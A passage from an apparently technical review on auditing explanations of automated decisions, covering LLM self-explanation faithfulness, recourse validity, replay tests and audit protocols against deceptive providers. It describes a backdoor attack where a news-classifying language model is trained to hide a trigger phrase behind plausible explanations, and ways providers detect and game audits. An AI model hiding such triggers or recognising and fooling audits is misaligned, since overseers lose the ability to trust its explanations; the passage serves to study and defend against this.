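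Much of this benefit remained when the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 points lower, a difference they attribute to the model's knowledge of itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no advantage from self-knowledge in a different test. They trained two models on the same record of the first model's behaviour, and the first predicted that behaviour no better than the second did.

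Some explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. This happened for about 15% of explanations from the smallest model and 6% to 9% from the larger ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. If sex was not supposed to matter, the two choices are inconsistent, and the explanation hid this even though nobody intended to deceive.

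Such cases were not typical. On the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when the similar case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in sex, race or age. An auditor who found that a provider's explanations were misleading more often when the similar case differed in sex would therefore have a reason to investigate.

A provider that falsifies explanations at random is much harder to catch. Suppose 7% of its explanations are badly misleading by accident, and it deliberately falsifies another 1%. Even an auditor who knew the normal rate exactly would have to check about 4,200 explanations to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If honest explanations were never misleading, 161 would be enough, because a single misleading one would prove falsification.

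Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for models that have a reason to hide something. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines a deliberate attack in which the attacker alters a language model that sorts news articles by topic, so that a planted phrase determines the label. The attacker also trains the model to give a plausible explanation based on the article. This explanation may quote the article accurately but omit the phrase's effect. When the better of two detection scores was set to flag 10% of clean articles, 46% to 63% of attacks still succeeded.

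### Changing the factors a model names

An auditor can test a self-explanation by altering the facts it cites. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to models that matched 100 fictional clients to financial advisers. Each model chose one of 13 advisers and said which three of the client's 18 features had influenced it most. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and recorded how often the choice changed. In 57.6% of cases, at least one unnamed feature had more effect than the weakest named one.

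That figure is partly due to the comparison, which sets the strongest of 15 unnamed features against the weakest of three named ones, with each score coming from only three trials. In a second task, where models rated the risk of prompts containing three or four risky elements, few elements were left to omit and the rate was 25.8%. Still, an explanation that omits a major influence is a problem for anyone who relies on it, and a provider could deliberately omit one with little risk of standing out.

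*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) applies the same idea to alerts about possible money laundering. Its system removes or alters a key fact, such as a link to a suspicious account, and checks whether the recommendation and the written reasons change accordingly. If the reasons still cite a removed transaction, they cannot be based on the evidence. The system scored 0.76 out of 1 on this check, but only on synthetic data.

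Karvonen and colleagues automated the search for causes that no explanation mentions. An AI agent guesses why a model behaved as it did, edits the prompt, and collects 30 new responses to see whether the behaviour changes. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the error. Each investigation cost about one to two dollars, so an auditor could afford one for every disputed decision.

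Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour worked well, even on new kinds of prompts. Less direct methods did worse. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict which edits would matter, and training models to write better explanations had mixed results. The new explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

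However, changing one fact at a time can miss facts that matter to the decision. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough for a refusal, fixing only one leaves the refusal in place, so each problem looks irrelevant when tested alone.

### A true reason that does not help

This situation is common when fixed rules make the decision and a language model only describes it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars admission. A language model given the rules and the application explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. The explanation was true and cited the correct regulation. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, the authority will refuse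 it because of the house.

Arunkumar calls the missing property "recourse validity". An explanation has it if changing the facts it cites, and nothing else, could reverse the decision. The change must not alter what the person is asking for, since a student who is refused one grant gains nothing from advice to apply for another.

Whether a single reason is enough follows from the rules alone:

1. A reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal, whatever the other facts are.
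2. As long as one reason remains fully in place, the refusal stands. The applicant therefore has to change at least one fact in every reason.
3. An explanation that cites one reason points only to the facts in that reason. Changing them affects another reason only if the two have a fact in common.
4. If the cited reason shares a fact with every other reason, no reason has to remain in place, so some change to the cited facts leads to approval.

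The family's two reasons, its assets and its house, have nothing in common, so neither is enough alone. Another lender might refuse anyone without a permanent contract who either earns less than €30,000 or is under 25. An applicant aged 23 who earns €27,000 without a permanent contract would be refused on both grounds. An explanation that cites the contract and the income is recourse-valid, because a permanent contract removes both obstacles. But if the applicant responds by earning €32,000 instead, the lender will refuse again, because the applicant is still under 25 and has no permanent contract. Recourse validity therefore guarantees that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision, but not that the recipient will choose that change.

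Arunkumar translated seven sets of rules into programs that can check every combination of facts. Three cover American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to software systems. In six of the seven, when a refusal had at least two reasons, fixing any single one was not enough to reverse it in 95% to 100% of cases. In the seventh, all the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, and fixing any one of them was enough. These percentages weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not show how often real applicants have several problems at once.

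### How often models name enough reasons

The study collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. In most of the tests, the models could read the rules. The standard prompt asked them to write two to four sentences for an audit log. On refusals with several reasons, five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time. The rate was 44% to 97% for four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, and 23% to 70% for eleven smaller ones. When four of the open models were allowed to reason before answering, their rates rose from 40–77% to 89–99%.

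The number of reasons made a large difference:

| Reasons for refusal | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule that caused the refusal raised scores by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. The frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. Asking what the applicant would need to change made almost no difference for the three small models that Arunkumar tested.

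The small models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and more of them were irrelevant. Citing every fact that the applicant can change always passes the test if recourse exists, so a provider could comply by burying the useful facts in a long list. An auditor should therefore also check what share of the cited facts contributed to the refusal. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the American credit rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. But in this study, for refusals with four or more reasons, the smallest change that worked involved 4.5 facts on average.

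The results also show how a provider could make explanations less useful without writing anything false. It could choose a small, cheap model, ask for short answers, or withhold the rules from the model. Without the rules, the strongest open model fell from 100% to 15% on public housing. In a separate test with invented rules, reversing their order raised one small model from 32% to 65%, although the order never affected a decision. A provider could choose the less helpful order, and an auditor would need to see the prompt and try alternatives to detect this.

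### Asking whether the reason is true

An automated check that tests only whether the cited reason is correct cannot detect this failure. Researchers often evaluate such checks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that the check gives a higher score to a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse than to a randomly chosen one that does not, with ties counting as half. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

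Arunkumar compared each explanation with the rules that had caused the refusal. For the small open models, this check scored 0.93 on refusals with a single reason, where naming that reason is enough. On refusals with several reasons, it scored 0.49 across all 20 models. It could not separate helpful explanations from unhelpful ones because both usually named a true reason. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason completely, 37% would still have left the person refused.

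Using another language model as a judge does not solve the problem if the judge gets the same question. In the study, three judges received the rules, the case and the explanation, and rated whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the cited facts would lead to approval. The table shows how well each rating identified recourse-valid explanations.

| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would the change work? |
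|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two ratings for truth. Two of the judges were very good at predicting the outcome, but the third was not, so an auditor has to test a judge on cases with known answers before relying on it. The judges also had the full rules, which an auditor who has only the letter and the application cannot provide.

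Other studies confirm that judges are poor at noticing what an explanation leaves out. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on decisions governed by written policies, contracts and regulations. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds. For example, a model might correctly reject a claim but cite a missed deadline that had been validly waived, without mentioning that the policy did not cover the claim. The best of 17 existing evaluators scored 0.58 at telling complete grounds from incomplete ones, and a model trained for the task scored 0.69. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports scores of 0.49 to 0.66 for judges that looked for omissions in medical answers.

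*LogicGraph* (2026) suggests a cause. In one of its examples, a formal checker rejected a proof that left out a necessary rule, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they had supplied the missing rule themselves. This also helps a dishonest provider, since a judge may fill in what the provider deliberately left out of an explanation. Asking about the outcome probably works better because the judge has to go through the remaining rules to answer.

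### Carrying out the advice

Carrying out an explanation's advice tests the explanation, just as the flip rate tests a promise. Arunkumar had a language model turn each explanation into specific changes, applied them to the case and ran the rules again. When three small models had to tell applicants exactly what to change, more than 80% of their explanations contained a change specific enough to try. Only 17% to 21% led to approval, although 25% to 34% were recourse-valid. In letters that 13 models wrote to the applicants, the advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, compared with recourse validity of 37% to 95%.

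The gap arises because recourse validity counts any change to the cited facts that would work, including changes the letter never suggests. An auditor who wants to know whether applicants can rely on a letter should therefore carry out its advice as written. Recourse validity is still useful for finding explanations that are very unlikely to help applicants. When the three small models were asked what to change, advice from explanations that failed the recourse validity test worked at most 2% of the time.

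To test the advice, an auditor must turn ordinary sentences into data, which can introduce errors. For the simpler task of identifying the cited facts, the extraction model's output and a human's reading led to the same verdict on recourse in 95% of 200 explanations. Nobody checked by hand how well the model identified the proposed changes. Vague advice is also a problem, because an auditor cannot run "improve your financial position" through a decision system. Explanations this vague should count as failures, or a provider could avoid the check by never being specific.

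A provider with access to its own rules can avoid most of these problems before it sends a letter. When Arunkumar gave three small models every reason computed from the rules, an average of 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid. The provider can also test the advice in each letter on its decision system and rewrite any letter whose advice fails. A provider that skips this test has a weak defence if it blames the language model for bad advice.

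## Testing explanations against the deployed system

An auditor outside the provider can also carry out the advice in a letter and see what happens. This test, called replay, requires the original application, the letter and access to the channel that applicants use. It has four steps:

1. Resubmit the original application unchanged. If the lender now approves it, the system has changed since the letter or decides partly at random, and the remaining steps prove little.
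2. Make exactly the change the lender named, and adjust any field that depends on it, such as monthly income when annual income rises.
3. Submit the changed application. If the lender approves it, the explanation passes.
4. If the lender refuses it, submit it again, then increase the change in small steps until the lender approves. The extra amount is the shortfall.

The explanation fails if the system still refuses the applicant and the shortfall is too large to be due to rounding. A letter that told the applicant in G to earn €1,000 more would fail because the applicant would still be €1,000 short.

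Some developers build replay into the system. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a language model that labels network traffic, then proposes one replacement in the data that should reverse its label. The program makes the replacement and scores the result.

Replay is harder for an outside auditor. Stating a false income on a live loan application could count as fraud, so the auditor will usually need the lender's permission, and asking for it warns the lender. Replay also works only if the system scores the case the auditor submits. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different case. The developer picked the most similar case that had the opposite decision and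 about the same confidence.

When the detector saw only the query and the decision, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, the same as guessing, no matter how many queries it learned from. Adding the model's raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding its internal layers raised it by about 0.11 more. An auditor therefore can't recognise a false reply from the reply alone, and has to compare it with something else, such as the decision that a real applicant with the same data received.

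### Repeating and varying the request

To test stability, an auditor needs a case and access to the provider's explanations. The auditor requests an explanation for the same case several times, then for slightly different cases, and records the changes listed in each explanation and the effort they would take. If neither the model nor the search involves randomness, repeated requests for the same case should return identical explanations.

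For the slightly different cases, there is an exact limit on how much the cost can vary. Suppose two applications differ only by €100 of income. The poorer applicant could earn €100 more and then make the same change as the richer one, so the smallest sufficient change can cost the poorer applicant at most €100 more. The same reasoning works in the other direction. If c(x) is the cost of the smallest sufficient change for case x, and d(x, y) is the distance between two cases, then:

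|c(x) − c(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

This holds for any model, as long as both costs are measured with the same distance function and the applicants are allowed to change the features on which they differ. If the reported costs differ by more, at least one of the suggested changes is insufficient or larger than necessary.

The 36-month loan application in the earlier example fails this test. The search returned a term of 24 months, at a distance of 1.00. When started from 36.5 months, it returned 38 months, at a distance of 0.125. The two starting applications are only 0.04 apart, so 24 months cannot have been the smallest change for the first one. But a gradient search that nobody has manipulated can make the same mistake, so this failure doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the explanation, only that it was poor.

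Passing the test is even less informative. The model that Slack and colleagues trained produced easy recourse only after a particular small adjustment to the data, and an auditor who varies 99 features at random is unlikely to find that adjustment. A substitute model can also give perfectly stable explanations. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) demonstrates attacks that force wrong decisions while keeping the explanation close to the original.

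Repeating a request is also difficult when the system bases its results on a user's history, because each request adds to that history. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of the video platform TikTok, avoids this problem by cloning test accounts. The copies start with the same history, so the auditor can use a different control on each and compare the results.

### Comparing explanation methods

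The auditor can also generate counterfactuals for the same case with several independent programs and run each one through the deployed system. If a smaller change than the one in the explanation produces the desired decision, any claim that the explanation named the smallest change is false, but the change it named may still work.

Counting how often a feature appears in the explanations is a more informative test for selection. If independent programs propose a change of group for a third of refused applicants in G and the lender never does, the lender is excluding that feature, whatever its reason. Comparing individual explanations is less informative because naming different features does not count as a failure, and Hinns and colleagues found that measures of quality often cannot reveal selection either.

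If a letter lists reasons instead of a specific change, the auditor also has to choose whether to test that the reasons were sufficient for the refusal or that they were necessary. When an applicant has two problems that would each lead to refusal, a letter that names only one passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, because fixing that problem alone would not change the decision.

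Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that three common tests of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that an auditor has to justify which cases to compare, what counts as agreement and how to combine the results. They examined a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons in credit denial notices, and found that the legal setting supported some of the procedure's choices but left others open. Replaying a counterfactual explanation avoids much of this problem because the explanation specifies the case to test.

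### Combining methods as a defence

Several explanation methods used together might be harder to fool than one. Rieger and Hansen (2020) tested this on image classifiers in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*. For these classifiers, an explanation is a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. The attacker altered an image slightly so that its heatmap would resemble that of another image. An attack on one explanation method usually worked much less well on another.

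They then averaged the heatmaps of three methods and let the attacker, who knew which methods they had used, target the average. Averaging weakened the attack but did not stop it. Over 100 images, the attack raised the correlation with the false heatmap by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for attacks on single methods. By squared error, the average was barely better than the best single method.

This attacker could change the image but not the model. Rieger and Hansen note that in earlier research, attackers who could change the model's weights fooled every method considered. A provider can change the weights, so their result offers little evidence about the main threat to recipients. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists aggregation among the known defences and describes an open debate over whether to repair explanation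 methods or the models.

Averaging does not work for counterfactuals. The average of "24 months" and "38 months" is 31 months, which the lender in the example would refuse. An auditor should keep the smallest valid change that any method finds. Adding a method can then never make the result worse, and a provider has to hide the small change from every method at once. Slack and colleagues did not try to do this.

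### Pooling letters

Recipients who have no access to the system can pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. If more income never counts against an applicant, a letter that gives €29,000 and a permanent contract as sufficient is contradicted when someone with €29,500 and otherwise the same data is refused. Recipients can also check whether people with the same data got the same explanation. Andreou and colleagues ran their own Facebook advertisements, 65 of which reached more than one volunteer. The explanations differed for only four of these, and in all four cases the volunteers' data differed too.

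In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases such a group needs. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that applies within a limited region around the recipient's case. The group counts how often real decisions inside that region break the rule. To estimate how many explanations are inaccurate, it needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation covers.

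About 30 of every 1,000 pooled decisions can test an explanation that covers 3% of applicants, but the group needs 100,000 decisions to get about ten that can test one covering 0.01%. The region an explanation covers shrinks quickly as features are added. In an example that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed, a linear rule for a case with 20 features could be right in more than five-sixths of its region only if that region held at most about one case in 1.2 billion.

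They conclude that users without access to the model can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that passing their check would be necessary but not sufficient. But their auditor receives cases at random, whereas someone who can replay cases chooses which one to submit and doesn't have to wait for a matching applicant. A group of recipients can also get lucky, since one clear contradiction shows that an explanation is false.

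### How many explanations to check

If a share p of a provider's explanations is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of false explanations | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a small share p of the explanations is false, an auditor needs about 3/p checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who finds no false explanation in 299 checks can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are false, but not that none are. This assumes that a check always recognises a false explanation. If checks miss half of them, the chance of finding one in each check is halved, and the auditor needs 119 checks instead of 59 to detect a share of 5% with the same probability.

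A provider that falsifies explanations selectively keeps p small. Suppose a lender sends 10,000 refusal letters a year and falsifies 100, all of them among the 200 letters to applicants in G without a permanent contract. Since 1% of the letters are false, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. An auditor could instead sort the letters into 20 groups by protected attribute, contract and income, and check five from each, which is also 100 letters. Half the letters in one group are false, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%.

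Stratified sampling works if the auditor's groups roughly match the people the provider targets, and it gains little if the provider selects people by some feature the auditor did not consider. The auditor also has to weight the results by group size. If the only false letter found is among the five checked from a group of 200, the estimate is about 40 false letters out of 10,000, or 0.4%, although 1% of the checks failed.

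A sample of practical size is unlikely to catch a provider that falsifies one letter to discourage its recipient. A sample of 299 from 10,000 letters has only a 3% chance of including that letter. The recipient therefore needs a way to request a replay.

### Innocent causes and false alarms

Explanations that nobody has tampered with also fail some of these tests, so an auditor needs to know how often this happens before calling a discrepancy tampering. On Facebook, Andreou and colleagues recorded 12,144 advertisements that the same user saw more than once. For about 360 of them (3%), the explanation differed between viewings. In 55% of these cases the explanations gave different locations, possibly because the user had been somewhere else.

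A model update can invalidate an explanation that was true when the lender sent it. Ideally, the auditor replays the case on the model version that made the decision. If the lender did not keep that version, the auditor can resubmit old applications that the lender approved by a narrow margin and see how many it now refuses. Applications approved by a wide margin would be a poor control, because most counterfactuals pass only narrowly.

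The auditor can detect randomness by submitting the same case repeatedly. Tests also need a tolerance for rounding. If a lender rounds to the nearest €1,000, the named amount can be up to €500 too low without any intent to mislead. The auditor also needs a baseline for how much methods normally disagree, which can be measured by running unmanipulated programs with different settings on the same cases.

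With the share q of honest explanations that fail, the auditor can set an alarm threshold. It is the smallest number k for which k or more failures in n checks would be sufficiently unlikely if every explanation were honest:

P(X ≥ k) ≤ α, where X follows a binomial distribution with n checks and failure rate q

The auditor must set the false-alarm rate α according to how many groups it tests. With 20 independent groups and a 5% rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% rate by 20 keeps that chance below 5%. The auditor should fix all of these numbers before seeing any results, because choosing them afterwards would give the audit the same weakness as letting a provider choose its criterion afterwards.

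### Audits of working systems

Published audits of explanations from working systems are rare. Besides the Facebook study, one of the clearest is *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024), which used automated TikTok accounts whose every action was known. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. The account's history is enough to show that this reason was false, without a statistical baseline. The audit does not establish why TikTok gave it.

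Such findings can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated audits of the platform's feed personalisation about three years later and got significantly different results. The work took roughly nine person-months. Changing only the evaluation metric could lead to completely different findings, which is another reason to fix the metric in advance.

The closest case to the lender example comes from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose examiners have inside access to lenders. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car lenders, some of whose credit models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not checked whether their procedures for choosing the reasons in refusal notices were accurate. The examiners ordered them to test those procedures, and the lenders later reported on their efforts. The CFPB did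 not publish how many notices were wrong. None of these audits tested counterfactual explanations.

### One audit of the lender

Suppose the lender with the points system sent 4,000 refusal letters last year, 800 of them to applicants in G. An auditor has the letters, the applications, and permission to submit test cases.

The auditor plans to replay 60 letters to applicants in G and 60 to others. A simple random sample of 120 would include only about 24 from G. Because the lender rounds to the nearest €1,000, a letter will count as false only if the shortfall is more than €500.

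To set the baseline, the auditor resubmits 200 approved applications, 100 from each group, choosing those with the lowest incomes for their contract type. The lender now refuses two of them even with €500 more income. That is a refusal rate of 1%, but with only 200 cases the true rate could be as high as about 3%, so the auditor uses 3%. At that rate, 60 honest letters would produce five or more failures 3.4% of the time and six or more 0.9% of the time. The auditor sets the alarm at six, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in either group below 2%.

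This threshold limits what the audit can find. The auditor has a 99% chance of noticing if 20% of the letters to G fail, but only a 56% chance if 10% fail.

In the replay, eleven letters to G fail, as does one of the other letters. The lender attributes the failures to an update it made to its model in June. But seven of the eleven letters were sent after the update, so it cannot explain those failures.

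The auditor then examines one failed letter more closely. It went to the applicant who earns €27,000, and the lender named €1,000. The auditor requests explanations for two nearly identical applications:

| Income | Increase the lender named | Result of replay |
|---|---|---|
| €26,900 | €2,100 | Approval |
| €27,000 | €1,000 | Refusal |
| €27,100 | €1,900 | Approval |

The lender gives unrounded amounts for test cases. The incomes differ by €100, but the named increases differ by €1,100 and €900, which breaks the limit on costs. The lender can evidently calculate the right amount, so a generally poor search program is unlikely to be the cause.

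Next, the auditor runs two independent counterfactual programs on the 60 cases from G. In 24 of them, both programs find that changing only the applicant's group would lead to approval, and replay confirms it. None of the 60 letters mentions the group. The pooled letters also indicate that group affects the decision. For applicants with a permanent contract, the accurate letters imply a minimum income for approval of €29,000 in G and €25,000 outside it.

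The auditor can now report that the lender's decisions depend on membership in G, that its letters leave this out, and that it gave false amounts to about 10% to 30% of refused applicants in G, or roughly 80 to 240 people. The auditor still does not know what produced the false amounts. An employee may have edited them, or the letter software may have a fault that affects certain records. To find out, the auditor needs the software and its logs.

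### Tests for each kind of tampering

The table sets these tests beside the ones from earlier sections.

| Tampering | Test | Access needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a change that does not work | Replay | Black-box access and the letter | Whether the error was deliberate |
| Explaining a substitute built for one case | Incoherent pairs; comparison of letters | Black-box access, or many letters | Discrimination through stand-ins such as postcode |
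| Explaining one substitute for a whole population | Comparison of its errors across groups | Decisions and queries to the substitute | Manipulation kept below the threshold |
| Answering an explainer's queries with another model | Comparison with answers to realistic cases | Black-box access and realistic cases | The provider's motive |
| Rewriting or distorting confidence scores | Calibration audit, overall and by group | Scores and actual outcomes | False confidence in refusals with no known outcome |
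| Promising too much | Flip rate of old letters | Black-box access and old letters | Whether promises will survive the next update |
| Training a model to hide cheap recourse | Stability test; several searches; exact search | Black-box access; the model for exact search | Without the model, that no cheaper change exists |
| Poisoning the training data | Comparison with a model trained without suspect records | Training data and code | Who added the records, or why |
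| Cherry-picking from a declared procedure | Rerun of the procedure | Models, code, data and seeds | Whether the provider chose the procedure for its results |
| Choosing a convenient model | Comparison with a pre-registered plan | The plan, code and data | Trials before the provider filed the plan |
| Leaving out a protected attribute | Replay with only that attribute changed | Black-box access | Use of stand-ins for the attribute |
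| Giving a true reason that does not help | Replay of the advice as written | Black-box access and the letter | Whether the provider or its language model caused the omission |

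## Auditing a provider that can recognise the audit

The tests so far assume that a lender treats an auditor's queries like customers' applications. A lender that can tell them apart can pass every test dishonestly. Suppose it told the applicant in G to earn €1,000 more. An auditor checks this advice by resubmitting the applicant's data with an income of €28,000, and the lender approves the test case, although it would refuse a real customer with the same data. It can also give the auditor equal decisions for cases that differ only in group, or confidence scores that it never sends to customers. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) recalls a similar case, in which Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and temporarily met the limits.

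In the attack on LIME and SHAP, the provider had to guess which queries were artificial. In a formal audit it may not need to guess, because regulators often announce the audit and send their queries through a dedicated interface that the provider runs. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies on this interface alone cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The provider knows the queries and the fairness measure, so it can choose answers that pass. The auditor cannot tell these from honest answers, because an honest provider with a fairer model could have given the same ones.

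### How few answers a provider has to falsify

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how little falsification is enough. Their auditor submits cases from two groups, compares the approval rates, and passes the provider if the gap is at most ε. If the real gap among these cases is d, and the smaller group has n_min cases, the number m of answers that the provider must falsify is at least:

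m ≥ (d − ε) × n_min, rounded up

In an audit of 400 cases split evenly between the two groups, one changed answer moves a group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so a lender can hide 0.01 of the gap with two false answers. If it approves 60% of applicants outside G and 40% in G, it can reduce the gap from 0.20 to 0.05 by falsifying only 30 of the 400 answers. If only 40 of the 400 cases come from the smaller group, one changed answer there moves the gap by 0.025, so one false answer is enough to hide 0.01.

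### Meta's Ad Library

A company can also exploit an audit without giving a false answer. Reuters reported such a case in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025). In 2024, Japanese regulators searched the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements, to see how well the company was dealing with scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

Internal documents that Reuters reviewed show that Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scams. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". According to one memo, staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week and none on the last four days. Japan did not introduce the advertiser checks that Meta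 feared, and Meta then built keyword lists for other countries so that it could mimic regulators' searches.

Meta's spokesperson replied that this was not misleading, because the company had also removed the advertisements from its platforms. The search results were true, but regulators were using them to judge the whole platform, and they stopped being representative once Meta had cleaned up the searches it thought regulators would run. (In December 2026 the EU reached preliminary findings that Meta had fallen short on scam advertisements, according to Abdullahi's (2026) *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*.) A lender could similarly take special care over explanations for the kinds of applicants that auditors usually test.

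### Canary queries

An auditor can catch false answers with canary queries, whose true answers it already knows from another source. If a customer has shown the auditor a refusal, and the lender approves the same application in the audit, one of the two decisions needs explaining. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching the provider as:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q m/n)ᵏ

Here n is the number of audit queries, m the number of falsified answers, k the number of canaries, and q the chance that the provider can't tell a canary from the other queries. With two false answers among 400 and q = 1, each canary has a 0.5% chance of receiving a false answer. With fifty canaries, the probability of detecting the falsification is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. If the provider recognises one canary in five, q is 0.8 and the probability falls to 18%.

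The formula treats the canaries as independent draws, but they are 50 different cases out of 400, so the exact figure for q = 1 is slightly higher, at 23.5%. To reach 95%, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 queries in advance, which would leave little to audit.

Good canaries are also hard to find. Godinot and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing the answers or querying the provider's public interface. Crowd workers can judge what the right answer is, but they don't know what the lender's system decides. Two of the models in the experiments below were right only about two-thirds of the time, so roughly a third of crowdsourced canaries would contradict an honest provider.

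Decisions that real customers received are better, but the lender may recognise a copy of an old application from its records. The auditor can avoid an exact match by making a small change that should not affect the answer. For example, if the lender refused an applicant with an income of €27,000, it should also refuse an otherwise identical applicant with €26,990, as long as a lower income never helps.

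### Hiding the audit in a larger set of cases

A provider that knows which 400 cases count can put its few false answers exactly where they help. Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol, R²esPIR, that withholds this knowledge:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases, for example 2,000 applications.
2. The provider decides all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, which works as a commitment.
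3. The auditor picks a random subset, for example 400 cases including the canaries. It fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups in this subset and checks the canaries.

To illustrate the third step, suppose the table holds the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third answer. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, encrypts each number, and sends the list to the provider. The provider multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results, which this kind of encryption allows without decrypting anything. The total is 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1, but only the auditor can read it. The provider uses every entry in the same way, so it can't tell which one the auditor wants.

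The provider now has to make the whole candidate set look fair. It also needs a margin, because a random subset can show a larger gap than the full set. Godinot and colleagues prove that it passes with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it falsifies this many answers in the right places:

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

In this formula, d is the gap in the candidate set, N_min is the size of the smaller group there, and n_min is its size in the subset. With 2,000 balanced candidates, 400 checked cases and a 95% chance of passing, hiding 0.01 of the gap takes (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000, or about 220 false answers instead of two.

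The paper presents this number as a lower bound on the provider's effort, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient, so a provider may need fewer. The margin of 0.21 is also larger than most tolerances. If the auditor tolerates a gap of 0.05, the provider can get only 0.05 below that, even by removing the gap entirely.

The next table shows this calculation for a lender that approves about half of all applicants and has a real gap of 0.06. The auditor tolerates a gap of up to 0.05 and uses 50 canaries that the lender cannot recognise.

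| Audit and response | False answers | Share of all answers | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that a canary exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases, lender hides 0.01 | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | Certain | 22% |
| Hidden subset, lender hides 0.01 | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | About half | 22% |
| Hidden subset, lender hides the whole gap | 60 of 2,000 | 3% | About three-quarters | 78% |

The lender's risk of being caught by the canaries depends on the share of its answers that are false, not the number. When it hides only 0.01 in the larger set, it therefore falsifies five times as many answers at the same risk. But it can no longer be sure of passing the audit, and to improve its chances it has to over-correct, which raises the share of false answers. Even an honest lender with no gap at all would fail about a quarter of the time, so 400 queries are too few for such a tight tolerance.

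### Calculated results and running costs

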